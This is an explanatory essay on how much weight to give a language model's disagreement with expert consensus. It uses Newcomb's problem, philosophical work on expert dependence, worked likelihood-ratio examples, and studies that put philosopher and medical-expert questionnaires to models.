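# When a language model disagrees with experts: telling better reasoning from repeated opinion

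## What it means for a model to disagree with experts

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with further training in answering questions, and people now ask them about matters on which specialists have views, such as how to treat an illness, how to read a statute, or what a rational person would choose in a philosophical puzzle. The model usually gives the answer a specialist would give. When it gives a different one, it may have worked out something the specialists overlooked, repeated an opinion from its training text, or misinterpreted the phrasing of the question, and the answer can be worded the same way in all three cases.

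The expert consensus on a question is the answer most qualified people in the field hold or, if there is no majority, the most common answer, according to a survey, guideline or answer key. This standard is loose, since it covers both near-unanimity and a leading view held by less than half of the experts. How to interpret a disagreement depends on the type of question. A capability question, such as "What does this theory recommend here?", has an agreed correct answer, so a model that gives a different one has usually made a mistake. An attitude question asks which side of a live dispute the model takes, so a model that departs from the consensus is taking a position, which may be good or bad.

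### How a language model gets its answers

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, developers run a network of simple computing units through trillions of words from websites, books, articles and computer code. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's numerical weights so that the token that actually came next would have got a higher probability. Given "To be or not to", a trained model puts most of its probability on "be". This procedure does not reward truth as such. To predict well, a model has to be able to continue an essay for a view as well as an essay against it.

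Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on chosen examples of prompts with good responses, then on people's rankings of responses, so that it comes to favour the kind that people rank as helpful, honest and harmless. In a further stage, the most advanced models learn to write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before the answer.

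A model's training text ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff. If a medical society reverses a recommendation a month later, the change reaches the model only if someone puts it in the prompt or connects the model to a search engine. A reversal shortly before the cutoff can also cause trouble, because a recommendation that stood for thirty years appears in thirty years of textbooks, while its replacement appears in perhaps a few months of articles.

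A language model answers a question by computing a probability for each possible next token, picking one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Chatbots commonly pick with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

### Newcomb's problem

Experts have disagreed about some questions, such as Newcomb's problem, for so long that a model could have read hundreds of arguments on each side. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist who devised it, William Newcomb. A person faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that the person would take that box alone. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by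 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time and has already left.

| | Forecast was one box | Forecast was two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two rules of choice pull apart here. Evidential decision theory counts what an act causes and also what the act is evidence for. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so a follower of the rule weights each payoff by how likely it is given the act. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, gives the resulting values:

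- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, and nothing the person does now can affect a box that the predictor filled earlier. The probability *p* that this box holds the million is therefore the same for both acts. Taking only that box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is.

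The clash arises even if the predictor is barely more accurate than a coin toss. If the predictor is right with probability *R*, the evidential sum is higher for taking one box whenever *R* exceeds 0.5005, while the causal sum is higher for taking two boxes at every value of *R*.

One-boxers point out that about ninety-nine of every hundred people who take one box go home with a million dollars, while about ninety-nine of every hundred who take both go home with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that the money is already there or it isn't, and that an onlooker who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever was inside. Causal decision theorists' standard reply to the results, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that the problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. On this view, the one-boxers were offered more money and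 still passed up $1,000 of it.

Each side also has a case that counts against the other. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion causes both a taste for it and lung cancer. Taking up smoking would then be evidence of a higher cancer risk without raising that risk. By the usual evidential calculation, people should still abstain, though abstaining would not benefit them. That seems to confuse correlation with cause. One-boxers can answer with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two isolated players does better by betraying the other, though both do better if neither betrays. Suppose the players are psychological twins who think exactly alike. Causal decision theorists recommend betrayal, so twins who follow their advice both do worse than twins who ignore it. The two camps disagree about whether a choice's value as evidence about something already fixed can ever be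 a reason to make it.

The 2020 PhilPapers Survey, a poll of professional philosophers, included the question "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 who answered accept or lean towards two boxes and 31% one box. The other 30% or so gave a different response, such as being undecided. A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The 48 decision theorists who answered favoured two boxes more strongly, by 73% to 21%. In comparable departments, the share for each answer changed by little more than one percentage point between 2009 and 2020.

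The decision theory researchers Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein gathered every poll on Newcomb's problem they could find. According to *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, most polls of groups outside the profession came out closer to an even split, with a tendency towards taking one box.

A model that answers "one box" therefore disagrees with most decision theorists, who favour two boxes by more than three to one. Philosophers at large also favour two boxes, by eight points, while the public may well favour one. In a case like this, it is debatable who counts as an expert. The survey figures could arise because studying decision theory persuades people to choose two boxes, or because people who already favour two boxes are more likely to study decision theory.

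### What could produce a dissenting answer

Suppose a model answers "one box" to the survey's question. At least five explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

The most interesting case is independent inference, in which the model reaches its answer by working from premises, so that the answer would change if the premises did. In Newcomb's problem, a model that works through the evidential calculation should take one box when the predictor is 99% accurate. It should take both when the predictor is right half the time, because one box is then worth an expected $500,000 and two boxes $501,000. A model that works through the causal calculation should take both boxes however accurate the predictor is. A model that still answers "one box" when the predictor is right only half the time is following neither rule, even if its explanation sounds good.

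The first explanation sceptics offer is recall, meaning that the model gives an answer because that answer, or a close variant, was in its training text. The recalled view might be a minority position within the field, such as one-boxing, which has had academic defenders for decades. It might also be a popular view from outside the field, like those found in the polls of non-philosophers, or an outdated one. Outdated text explains little about Newcomb's problem, where opinion hasn't changed, but it could explain a good deal in medicine, where guidelines change. A survey of philosophers is also a poor guide to a model's training text, because the people who write about a puzzle online are not a sample of the people who teach it.

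Post-training can give a model a leaning that has little to do with any argument in the pretraining text. People who rank responses judge many qualities at once, such as tone, clarity and caution, and their rankings can also reward particular opinions. If they happened to prefer answers that lead with the larger payoff, a model could come to favour taking one box in Newcomb's problem without anyone intending it. Developers can also train for a leaning on purpose, for instance towards official guidance on medical questions. This would bring a model closer to the consensus, so agreement with experts needs explaining as much as disagreement does.

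A model's answer can also depend on wording and chance. The survey's question mentions "one box" first, which may affect the answer. A prompt that calls the predictor a superintelligence may draw a different answer from one that calls it a psychologist, and a model whose probabilities are close to even may give different answers on different runs. Question order can affect people's answers too. The same 2020 survey asked philosophers whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Among those who took a side, the share who would divert it differed by about 12 percentage points depending on whether a related question came before or after.

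Finally, the model and the experts may have answered different questions. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that fifty-seven years of debate over Newcomb's problem have produced no consensus because people have not considered it concretely, and that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. A fairly accurate but imperfect predictor could exist today, using statistical patterns that link people's traits to their choices. Neal argues that a rational person facing that predictor takes both boxes.

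Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy, by contrast, would require the predictor to simulate the person's thoughts. On a functionalist view of the mind, anything that carries out the right processes is conscious, so the simulated person would be conscious too and couldn't tell that they were the simulation. Someone choosing might therefore be the simulated person, whose choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. In that case, causal decision theory recommends taking one box. So two people who accept causal decision theory can give opposite answers because they have imagined different predictors. The survey's seven words don't specify which kind of predictor is meant, and neither does a figure of 99% on its own.

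Neal's conclusion is one side's view of a disputed problem, and a committed one-boxer will reject the half about statistical predictors. The point about mismatched questions still stands, and it also appears elsewhere in the debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can think it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction is made, but irrational to take one box after the box has been filled or left empty. A model that answers "one box" might be recommending the disposition while a philosopher who answers "two boxes" is judging the act, in which case their answers don't conflict.

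### Pattern matching, reasoning and the ground between

Most of the argument about dissenting answers is over whether the model inferred them independently or recalled them, and it grows out of a wider dispute about what language models do. One side holds that models match patterns. The best-known label for this view is "stochastic parrots", from Emily Bender and colleagues, which describes programs that string together likely words. The crudest version of the view, that models merely repeat memorised text, is false. Millière and Buckner point out that models memorise some passages word for word but have a limited capacity to do so, and that they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

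A more careful sceptic says that models interpolate, so they succeed only on cases that resemble their training examples. The evidence is that small changes to a task have often made performance collapse. In one test of planning with coloured blocks, GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved about 36% of the problems with helpful prompting. When the researchers replaced the familiar terms with unrelated words but kept the problems' structure, it solved almost none. If a model's dissenting answer comes from that sort of process, it reflects the text the model has seen and provides little evidence about Newcomb's problem.

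Others take the opposite view and hold that models reason. They can cite the valid step-by-step proofs that models now produce in advanced competition mathematics, as well as studies of networks' internal workings. In one such study, researchers trained a small network on simple programs in which one variable takes its value from another, which takes its value from a third. The network learned a general method for following these chains, regardless of the particular variables and values. Millière and Buckner also identify a bad sceptical argument, the "redescription fallacy", that because developers train models to predict tokens, predicting tokens is all that models do. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the goal a system was trained on isn't a full description of what the system does. The argument also leaves out post-training.

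The dispute is partly about what "reasoning" means. Some philosophers reserve the word for a thinker who takes the premises to justify the conclusion. That requires beliefs, and whether models have beliefs is disputed. Others require only a procedure that works the same way whatever the subject. This weaker sense is enough for judging a dissenting answer, because the reader needs to know whether the answer depends on the premises, a question that doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs.

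Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, take a middle position called context-directed extrapolation. On their account, a model extends what it learned at every stage from pretraining to safety training, and the prompt determines which part of that material it extends. Their simplest example is "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 = ?". In ordinary text, the most likely continuation is 11, but models answer 12 because they infer from the first two sums that they should add an extra one. A model that only repeated its training text could not do this, though the model is clearly still drawing on arithmetic it has seen before.

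The same paper argued, from tests of GPT-4 and older systems, that models could not apply a procedure to truly new material. Later models have gone well past those results, so the paper underestimated what models can do. Its account of where answers come from does not depend on that claim, and it also applies to Newcomb's problem. If the prompt selects what the model draws on, then wording often affects the answer by changing what the model recalls. A prompt in the style of a philosophy seminar may call up the causal arguments, and a prompt about a superintelligent predictor may call up forum posts in favour of one box.

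The middle position also suggests why "reasoning or memory?" is a poor question to ask about a single answer, since an answer can involve both. A model can recall an argument and then weigh it, just as a student who has read Nozick can go through the case for two boxes line by line and find it sound. This checking is useful because well-known arguments can be faulty. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, favour taking both boxes but reject the premise on which the standard argument for doing so rests. They give counterexamples to the premise and offer a different argument for the same choice. A model that recited the standard argument would reach the same conclusion as they do without noticing the faulty premise.

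Memory and inference can also conflict within one answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models develop a general mechanism for solving syllogisms, and that stored knowledge about the world can override it when the logically valid conclusion contradicts the model's training text. People similarly accept invalid arguments more readily when they find the conclusion believable.

Like models, experts get many of their opinions by reading. Few of the philosophers who favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem worked out the case for themselves before reading it in a book or hearing it in a seminar, and people don't dismiss their view for that reason. Experts earn some trust by being able to check an argument, notice when a changed detail breaks it, and drop it when it fails. A model could have some of that ability even if all its arguments came from its training text.

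The origin of a view also doesn't decide whether it is true. If one-boxing is the correct choice in Newcomb's problem, a model can be right after copying that answer from a forum post, or wrong after reasoning carefully to two-boxing.

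## How much a disagreement should count if the model may be repeating what it read

Someone who can follow a model's argument step by step can judge the argument without considering where it came from. Most people who ask a model about a drug or a contract can't do that. They know only that the model disagrees with specialists, so they have to treat its answer as evidence whose strength depends on its source.

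Philosophers studied this problem for human advisers long before chatbots existed. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice with no reliable opinions in a field can choose between two experts who contradict each other. What the novice learns about the speakers can matter a great deal. In one of Goldman's examples, a driver rests in a parked car with closed eyes while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he looks up and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. If he then learns that the speaker is repeating what a sighted friend whispers, he has reason to believe the descriptions again, but no more than if he had heard them from the friend.

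### Why an echo adds nothing

Goldman argues that a novice should not simply side with the larger group of experts. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from hearing one follower or a thousand repeat it. Low reliability can't explain this, because the followers hold the same beliefs as the guru and are therefore exactly as reliable.

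The explanation uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. If an expert gets four out of five yes-or-no questions right, that expert's "yes" has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, which turns even odds into odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Suppose two people, X and Y, both believe a claim H. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, the ratio for their two beliefs together is the product of two terms:

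- X's belief: P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)
- Y's belief, given X's: P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

If Y is a blind follower of X, both probabilities in the second term are 1, so the term equals 1 and Y's belief doesn't change the odds. The same is true if Y copies X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". Y adds evidence only if Y is more likely to share X's belief when it is true than when it is false.

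Y's agreement with X can add evidence in two ways. Y may reach the belief without going through X, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or Y may hear X's reasons, think of objections X never considered, and agree because those objections fail. The second way matters more for language models, because almost everything a model can draw on came from text. A model offers something of a second opinion if it finds an argument in its text and would have rejected a faulty one. If it would have repeated the dominant view however bad the arguments were, it is a non-discriminating reflector of its text.

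The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should presume experts are independent until they have a reason to think otherwise. Goldman replied that two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other. The presumption is even weaker for a language model, which has probably read the field's textbooks.

### Followers who choose whom to follow

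Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger group is often a bad idea, but argues that a dependent opinion can still count because followers may be good at choosing whom to follow. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, an overview of the debate, retell Coady's example of sensible people who trust a weather forecaster because they know the forecaster's record. These people may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting, in which case their trust is a reason to believe the forecast. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's book of that name, finds this persuasive. Even if most climate scientists took their view of global warming from a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to believe.

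Suppose, for example, that a forecaster is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a useless one, who is right 50% of the time. A forecast of rain then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3. A neighbour who knows nothing about weather always adopts a good forecaster's predictions, but adopts a useless one's only half the time. If the neighbour also expects rain, the combined ratio rises to about 3.3. True forecasts are more likely to come from good forecasters, so the neighbour is more likely to echo a true forecast than a false one, and Goldman's formula takes this difference into account. Coady's objection therefore counts against the claim that an echo is always worthless, but not against the formula.

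Whether a model's disagreement deserves credit depends on how the model came to favour one source over another. Pretraining doesn't directly reward truth, so it may teach a model little about which sources are reliable. Post-training might teach it more, if the people who rank responses prefer those that draw on reliable sources.

The philosopho Jennifer Lackey argued against the independence requirement in 2013. Barnett explains in *Belief Dependence* that Lackey distinguishes people who merely repeat a source from those who rely on it critically, by assessing its reliability and watching for contrary evidence. In her view, a critical follower's opinion adds support even if it rests entirely on the source. She thinks uncritical repetition adds none because someone who does it isn't a rational equal of the others, so no rule about independence is needed.

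Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational. Two methods of telling a chicken's sex are each 90% reliable, and nobody ever misapplies either. One person uses the first method and judges a chicken female, while millions use the second and judge it male. An onlooker should still think the two answers equally likely, because the millions were bound to agree with one another. According to Barnett, one opinion depends completely on another if someone who knew the second could have predicted the first with certainty, whether or not either caused the other. Two language models from different companies can be dependent in this sense even if neither learned from the other's answers.

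This account also explains what is right in Lackey's view. Beth, a student in Barnett's running example, gets five-sixths of logic questions right. Chad copies Beth's answers but has a 50% chance of catching and correcting each mistake. If Chad never changes a right answer, seeing the two agree should raise an onlooker's confidence in the answer from 83% to 91%. Agreement from an independent student as good as Beth would raise it to 96%. A model that recalls an argument and then checks it for faults is in much the same position as Chad, and the value of its agreement depends on how many faults it would catch.

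Barnett adds that people should judge dependence for each opinion separately, rather than once for each source. Chad might copy Beth only on the questions she feels surest about and work out the rest alone. Similarly, a model might recite the standard answer to a famous puzzle but reason about an obscure one, so no single estimate of how much it repeats will suit every question.

### Disagreeing with an adviser of unknown reliability

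A related debate is about what people should do when an equal disagrees with them. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, gives the argument for backing down. If two experts regard each other as equally likely to be mistaken, neither has a reason to prefer their own belief, so it seems that both should withhold judgement. Adam Elga and David Christensen are the best-known defenders of moving towards the other person's view. Thomas Kelly holds that someone who has responded correctly to the evidence may keep their belief. Elga and Kelly nevertheless agree that extra opinions count for little unless they are independent.

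A language model isn't obviously anyone's equal, and people often have little idea how reliable it is on a given kind of question. Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) extends the approach to advisers who are better or worse judges than oneself. The rule is to estimate, before thinking the question through, who would probably be right if the two sides disagreed, and to keep that estimate afterwards. Kelly's view gives more weight to how well a person has assessed the evidence, but this is little help to a novice who can't assess that evidence.

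Christensen's version also bars people from trusting an adviser less just because their own reasoning about the disputed question reached a different answer. This restriction hardly affects a novice, whose doubts about the model come from the experts. Suppose a reader is 95% sure of the experts' answer because of the consensus behind it, and thinks the model is equally likely to be a good adviser, right 90% of the time, or a useless one, right 50% of the time. The model then gives the opposite answer. The reader's confidence in that answer should rise from 5% to about 11%, while the chance that the model is a good adviser should fall from 50% to about 22%. If the reader had already known from the model's track record that it was a good adviser, their confidence in its answer should have risen to 32%.

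The source of an argument also affects how much of a reader's time it deserves. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that a text is better evidence that a view is worth considering if an expert wrote it than if a model generated the same words. Schwitzgebel grants that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it, but points out that readers can't check everything. His case rests partly on the claim that human experts think better than models. One commenter disputed that claim, and later models may undermine it. Another commenter, Dale Miller, replied that once a leading journal has published a paper, it matters much less whether a human wrote it.

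### A worked example

The following example is invented. A question has two possible answers, and one dominates the text a model read. The model repeats that answer with probability *r*, whether or not it is true. Otherwise the model reasons, and gets the right answer with probability *q* = 0.8. The reader already knows which answer dominates the text, so the likelihood ratio measures only the evidence that the model's answer adds.

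If the answer agrees with the text, it may come from repetition or from reasoning, and the ratio is

(*r* + (1 − *r*)*q*) ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)).

For a model that repeats what it read 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.96 ÷ 0.84, or 1.14. A reader who thought the two answers equally likely should become 53% confident in the model's answer. For a model that repeats what it read 20% of the time, the ratio is 0.84 ÷ 0.36, or 2.33, and the reader should become 70% confident.

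An answer that goes against the text can't come from repetition, so its ratio is (1 − *r*)*q* ÷ [(1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)]. The (1 − *r*) cancels, leaving *q* ÷ (1 − *q*), which is 4 at any value of *r* below 1. A model that mostly repeats its text will rarely contradict it, but when it does, its answer is as strong evidence as one from a model that always reasons. This seems a strong reason to take dissenting answers seriously.

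However, the ratio is 4 only if the model never departs by accident from what it read. Suppose that the model repeats the dominant view 80% of the time, picks an answer at random 10% of the time, and reasons the remaining 10%. If the dissenting answer is true, the model gives it with probability 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. If it is false, the probability is 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. The ratio falls to 1.86.

| How the model answers | Ratio if it agrees with the text | Ratio if it goes against the text |
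|---|---|---|
| Repeats 20%, reasons 80% | 2.33 | 4 |
| Repeats 80%, reasons 20% | 1.14 | 4 |
| Repeats 80%, random 10%, reasons 10% | 1.07 | 1.86 |

How often the model repeats its text doesn't affect the 1.86 either. For a dissenting answer, the ratio depends only on how the answers that aren't repeated divide between random and reasoned ones. If the random answers replaced repeated and reasoned ones in proportion, 18% of answers would still come from reasoning, and the ratio would be 2.26. If the model never reasoned, the ratio would be 1. Barnett describes a case without reasoning, in which Chad rolls a die, copies Beth's answer on any number but six, and writes the opposite on a six. When Chad disagrees with Beth, an onlooker learns only that the die came up six. For a language model, the noise includes the random choice of tokens and any quirk of wording that changes the answer for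 reasons unrelated to the truth.

The reader also has to know which view is more common in the model's training text, because a model that disagrees with experts may be repeating that text. Much of what a model read about Newcomb's problem, for instance, may come from people outside the profession, who lean towards one box. If so, a model that repeats its text would answer "one box". For a model that repeats 80% of the time and reasons the rest of the time, that answer then has a ratio of 1.14 instead of 4. A reader with no idea which answer is more common in the text should give each possibility a 50% chance. The ratio is then 0.56 ÷ 0.44, or 1.27, which is much closer to 1.14 than to 4.

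Even a ratio of 4 doesn't overturn a strong consensus. Suppose a reader is 90% confident in the experts' answer because the experts agree, and the model's reasoning errors are unrelated to the experts' errors. A dissenting answer with a ratio of 4 should lower the reader's confidence to 69%, and one with a ratio of 1.86 should lower it only to 83%. An accuracy of 80% may also be too high an estimate for the hard questions on which experts get stuck. If the model's reasoning is right 60% of the time, a noiseless dissent has a ratio of 1.5. If it is right half the time, the ratio is 1 and the dissent shouldn't change the reader's confidence.

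### Why agreement among models adds little

A reader unsure about one model's dissent might put the question to six more, and find that all seven answer "one box". How much this adds depends on how far the models' errors go together. The simplest calculation concerns numerical estimates. Averaging *n* independent estimates with equally large errors divides the variance of the error, a measure of its spread, by *n*. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger than that by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. The *n* estimates are then worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

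*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Seven models whose errors correlate at 0.75 count as much as 7 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.3, independent models. Asking more models of the same kind barely helps, since the total can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.33. At a correlation of 0.2, seven models would count as much as about 3.2 independent ones. The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no answers. Researchers can estimate the correlation by checking how often models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers.

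A high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that models are dependent. Barnett notes that two students who are each right five-sixths of the time must agree on at least two-thirds of questions, whether or not they work independently. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, finds a related error in the philosopher Finnur Dellsén's proof that agreement is more trustworthy among experts who decide more independently. Dellsén compared two groups, one more dependent than the other, and assumed they were equally likely to agree on a hypothesis if it was true. But members of the more dependent group agree more often overall, so the assumption implies that all of their extra agreement is on false hypotheses. If the groups were instead equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, the result would be reversed. The formula for correlated errors therefore can't take a rate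 of agreement alone as its input.

Wright still values independence, because a group with a wider range of critical viewpoints is less likely to accept a mistake. Ten identical experts who decide separately don't provide that range, and asking them is more like checking the same evidence ten times. Similarly, running one model ten times can reveal that an answer was a random fluke, but not that the model makes the same error every time. Advisers with different strengths are more useful. In Barnett's extreme case, two advisers never make the same mistake, so whenever they agree they must be right.

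The formula also applies to experts. The 48 decision theorists in the PhilPapers survey have probably read many of the same papers. If their errors correlated at 0.3 (an invented figure), all 48 would count for about as much as three independent judges. This is a reason to give a dissenting model somewhat more weight than the headcount suggests, unless the experts have checked the arguments critically enough to keep their errors independent.

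### Counting the experts twice

A recalled answer can still be good evidence. Suppose the experts' view dominates the model's training text, and the experts are right 90% of the time on questions of this kind. Someone who doesn't know what the experts think asks a model that repeats that view 80% of the time and otherwise reasons with 80% accuracy. The model will be right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 88% of the time. A model that only repeated the experts' view would be right 90% of the time, so recall helps this person.

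Suppose a reader has looked up the experts' answer and is 90% confident in it, which is odds of 9 to 1. The model then gives the same answer. If the reader treats the model as a separate adviser who is right 88% of the time, they will multiply the odds by 0.88 ÷ 0.12, or about 7.3, and become 98.5% confident. That counts the experts twice, because the model was probably repeating them. The correct multiplier is the 1.14 from the worked example, which raises their confidence to only 91%.

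*In defence of epistemic modesty* gives an example of people making the same mistake with one another. Adam puts the probability of a claim at 0.8, while Beatrice and Charlie each put it at 0.4. After hearing Adam's view, Beatrice moves to the average of their estimates, 0.6. Charlie then averages 0.4 with Adam's 0.8 and Beatrice's 0.6, and arrives at 0.6. This is higher than the average of the three original estimates, 0.53, because Beatrice's new figure already includes Adam's. Charlie could fix this by asking Beatrice what she thought before she spoke to Adam. A reader can't do the same with a language model that learned the experts' views in pretraining, because it has no earlier estimate.

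## Surveys that put experts' questions to models

How much weight a model's disagreement with experts deserves depends partly on facts about models, such as how often they agree with one another on questions that divide experts. The easiest way to gather such facts is to give models a questionnaire that experts have already filled in. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey suits this well because it covers 100 philosophical questions and gives the share of philosophers who favored each answer.

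*How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, a LessWrong post from January 2025, reports an early, informal attempt to put the survey to five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2. The prompt asked how each would answer the questions "if you had opinions on them". This wording gets around chatbots' tendency to avoid taking sides, but it also encourages the model to answer as an invented character with opinions, and a different prompt might produce a different character.

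### Agreement where philosophers divide

David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, put the same survey to a range of leading models. The university's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the models often agreed with each other on questions that divide philosophers. The agreement was surprising because companies market some of these models, such as Claude and Grok, as ideologically different.

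On a question that splits philosophers 60–40, two philosophers picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If models agree with each other much more often than that, they aren't behaving like separate members of the profession, and their agreement needs explaining. They may share good reasons, or training text and methods. We can't tell which from the philosophers' answers, because a question that divides them has no agreed answer to check the models against.

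The models also departed from philosophers in particular directions, for instance by favouring vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat. Freeborn found that their positions tended to match those of "Bayesian rationalists", who treat beliefs as probabilities to revise in the light of evidence, and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. These communities hold views on many subjects with little logical connection between them. A model that reasoned through each question separately could reach the same views, but copying them from the communities' writings would be easier. The match is therefore weak evidence that the models' views have a common source, but this applies to the views as a whole, and the case for vegetarianism may still be sound.

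Freeborn suggests training data and system prompts (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation) as possible causes. He is wary of calling the answers beliefs, since models often play a persona that the prompt suggests, may contradict themselves, and can change their answers under pressure from a user. But he thinks the answers show what positions a model expresses in the kind of conversation most people have with it. That is enough to tell a reader what a chatbot will probably say, but not whether to trust it.

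### Models imitating philosophers

Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, tested whether models can predict what individual philosophers think. They collected the public survey answers of 277 philosophers, along with a profile of each one's specialism, interests, doctoral institution and graduation year. They then gave the profiles to seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and asked them to answer the survey questions as each philosopher would.

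The researchers put the answers on a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept) and measured how much they varied on each question. The average variance was 0.062 for the real philosophers, 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's imitations and 0.026 for GPT-5.1's. Across the seven models, the real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the imitated ones. On ten questions, Claude gave the same answer for every philosopher it imitated.

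The models also exaggerated how far a philosopher's specialism predicts their opinions. In the full PhilPapers survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' imitations, the gap averaged 69 points. In four models' imitations, philosophers of biology were about 43 points more likely than others to hold that personal identity is a biological matter, though the survey found no significant link.

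Some of this uniformity may come from the method, because the researchers set the models to pick the most probable answer every time. Suppose 60% of philosophers accept a view and nothing in a profile helps to identify them. Guessing "accept" for everyone is right 60% of the time but produces no variance. Guessing "accept" for a random 60% would restore the variance but be right only 52% of the time. Similarly, if 60% of specialists and 40% of other philosophers hold a view, the most accurate guess is that all of the specialists hold it and none of the others do. A model could therefore produce a false consensus even if it estimates the split among philosophers correctly. This explanation works less well for the philosophers of biology, where the survey found no clear difference to exaggerate. But the sample of 277 contained fewer than five of those specialists, so the comparison relies on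 the larger survey.

Philosophers had also skipped 81% of the questions, often those outside their field, while the models skipped between 30% and 64%. Shi and Haupt also trained a model further on philosophers' answers to an earlier survey, from 2009. The retrained model better reproduced the overall pattern of links between questions, but on 15 questions it gave the same answer for every philosopher.

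The study raises the possibility that a model tries to give the experts' answer but is wrong about what they think. Its answer would then look like dissent, though the model was deferring to a consensus that doesn't exist. A simple contrast between recall and reasoning leaves out this case.

### Experts on a possible cause of cancer

Philosophy might be a special case, because so few of its questions have agreed answers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) covers a medical question with conflicting evidence: whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Seven specialists at the University of the Witwatersrand assessed 24 research papers, with three assigned to each. They filled in a long questionnaire about each paper's reliability, the strength of its evidence, and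 whether it met criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. Two models from Google and two from OpenAI filled in the same questionnaire.

The researchers tested whether each model answered like an expert by adding its answers to those of the three specialists and checking whether agreement fell. Adding GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano made no overall difference to agreement. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently rated the papers more favourably than the specialists did.

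The four models agreed with one another more than they agreed with the specialists, and more than the specialists agreed among themselves. Style could explain part of this for the written answers, because GPT-5 scored how much each pair of answers overlapped and models tend to write alike. But the researchers also checked the written answers by hand and found that models tended to leave out the same points about a study's methods, such as whether its sample was large enough. Because the models share these errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

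In one case in the study, all three specialists judged that a paper helped to meet a criterion about experimental evidence, but GPT-5 judged that it did not. The researchers found GPT-5's reasoning valid and closer to the criterion's written definition than the specialists' judgement. GPT-5 Nano also disagreed with three specialists, on a different criterion, and gave an equally valid reason, but it had applied that criterion inconsistently to other papers. The agreement scores counted both disagreements as failures to match the experts. The researchers could distinguish them only by reading the explanations and comparing them with the models' other answers.

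### Every model took one box

Newcomb's problem gives a sharper contrast, because most decision theorists favour taking both boxes and the models in early tests all favoured taking one. In June 2025, a blogger writing about decision theory reported that every model they tried took one box. In early 2026, another informal test got the same answer from seven models from different companies, including Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max.

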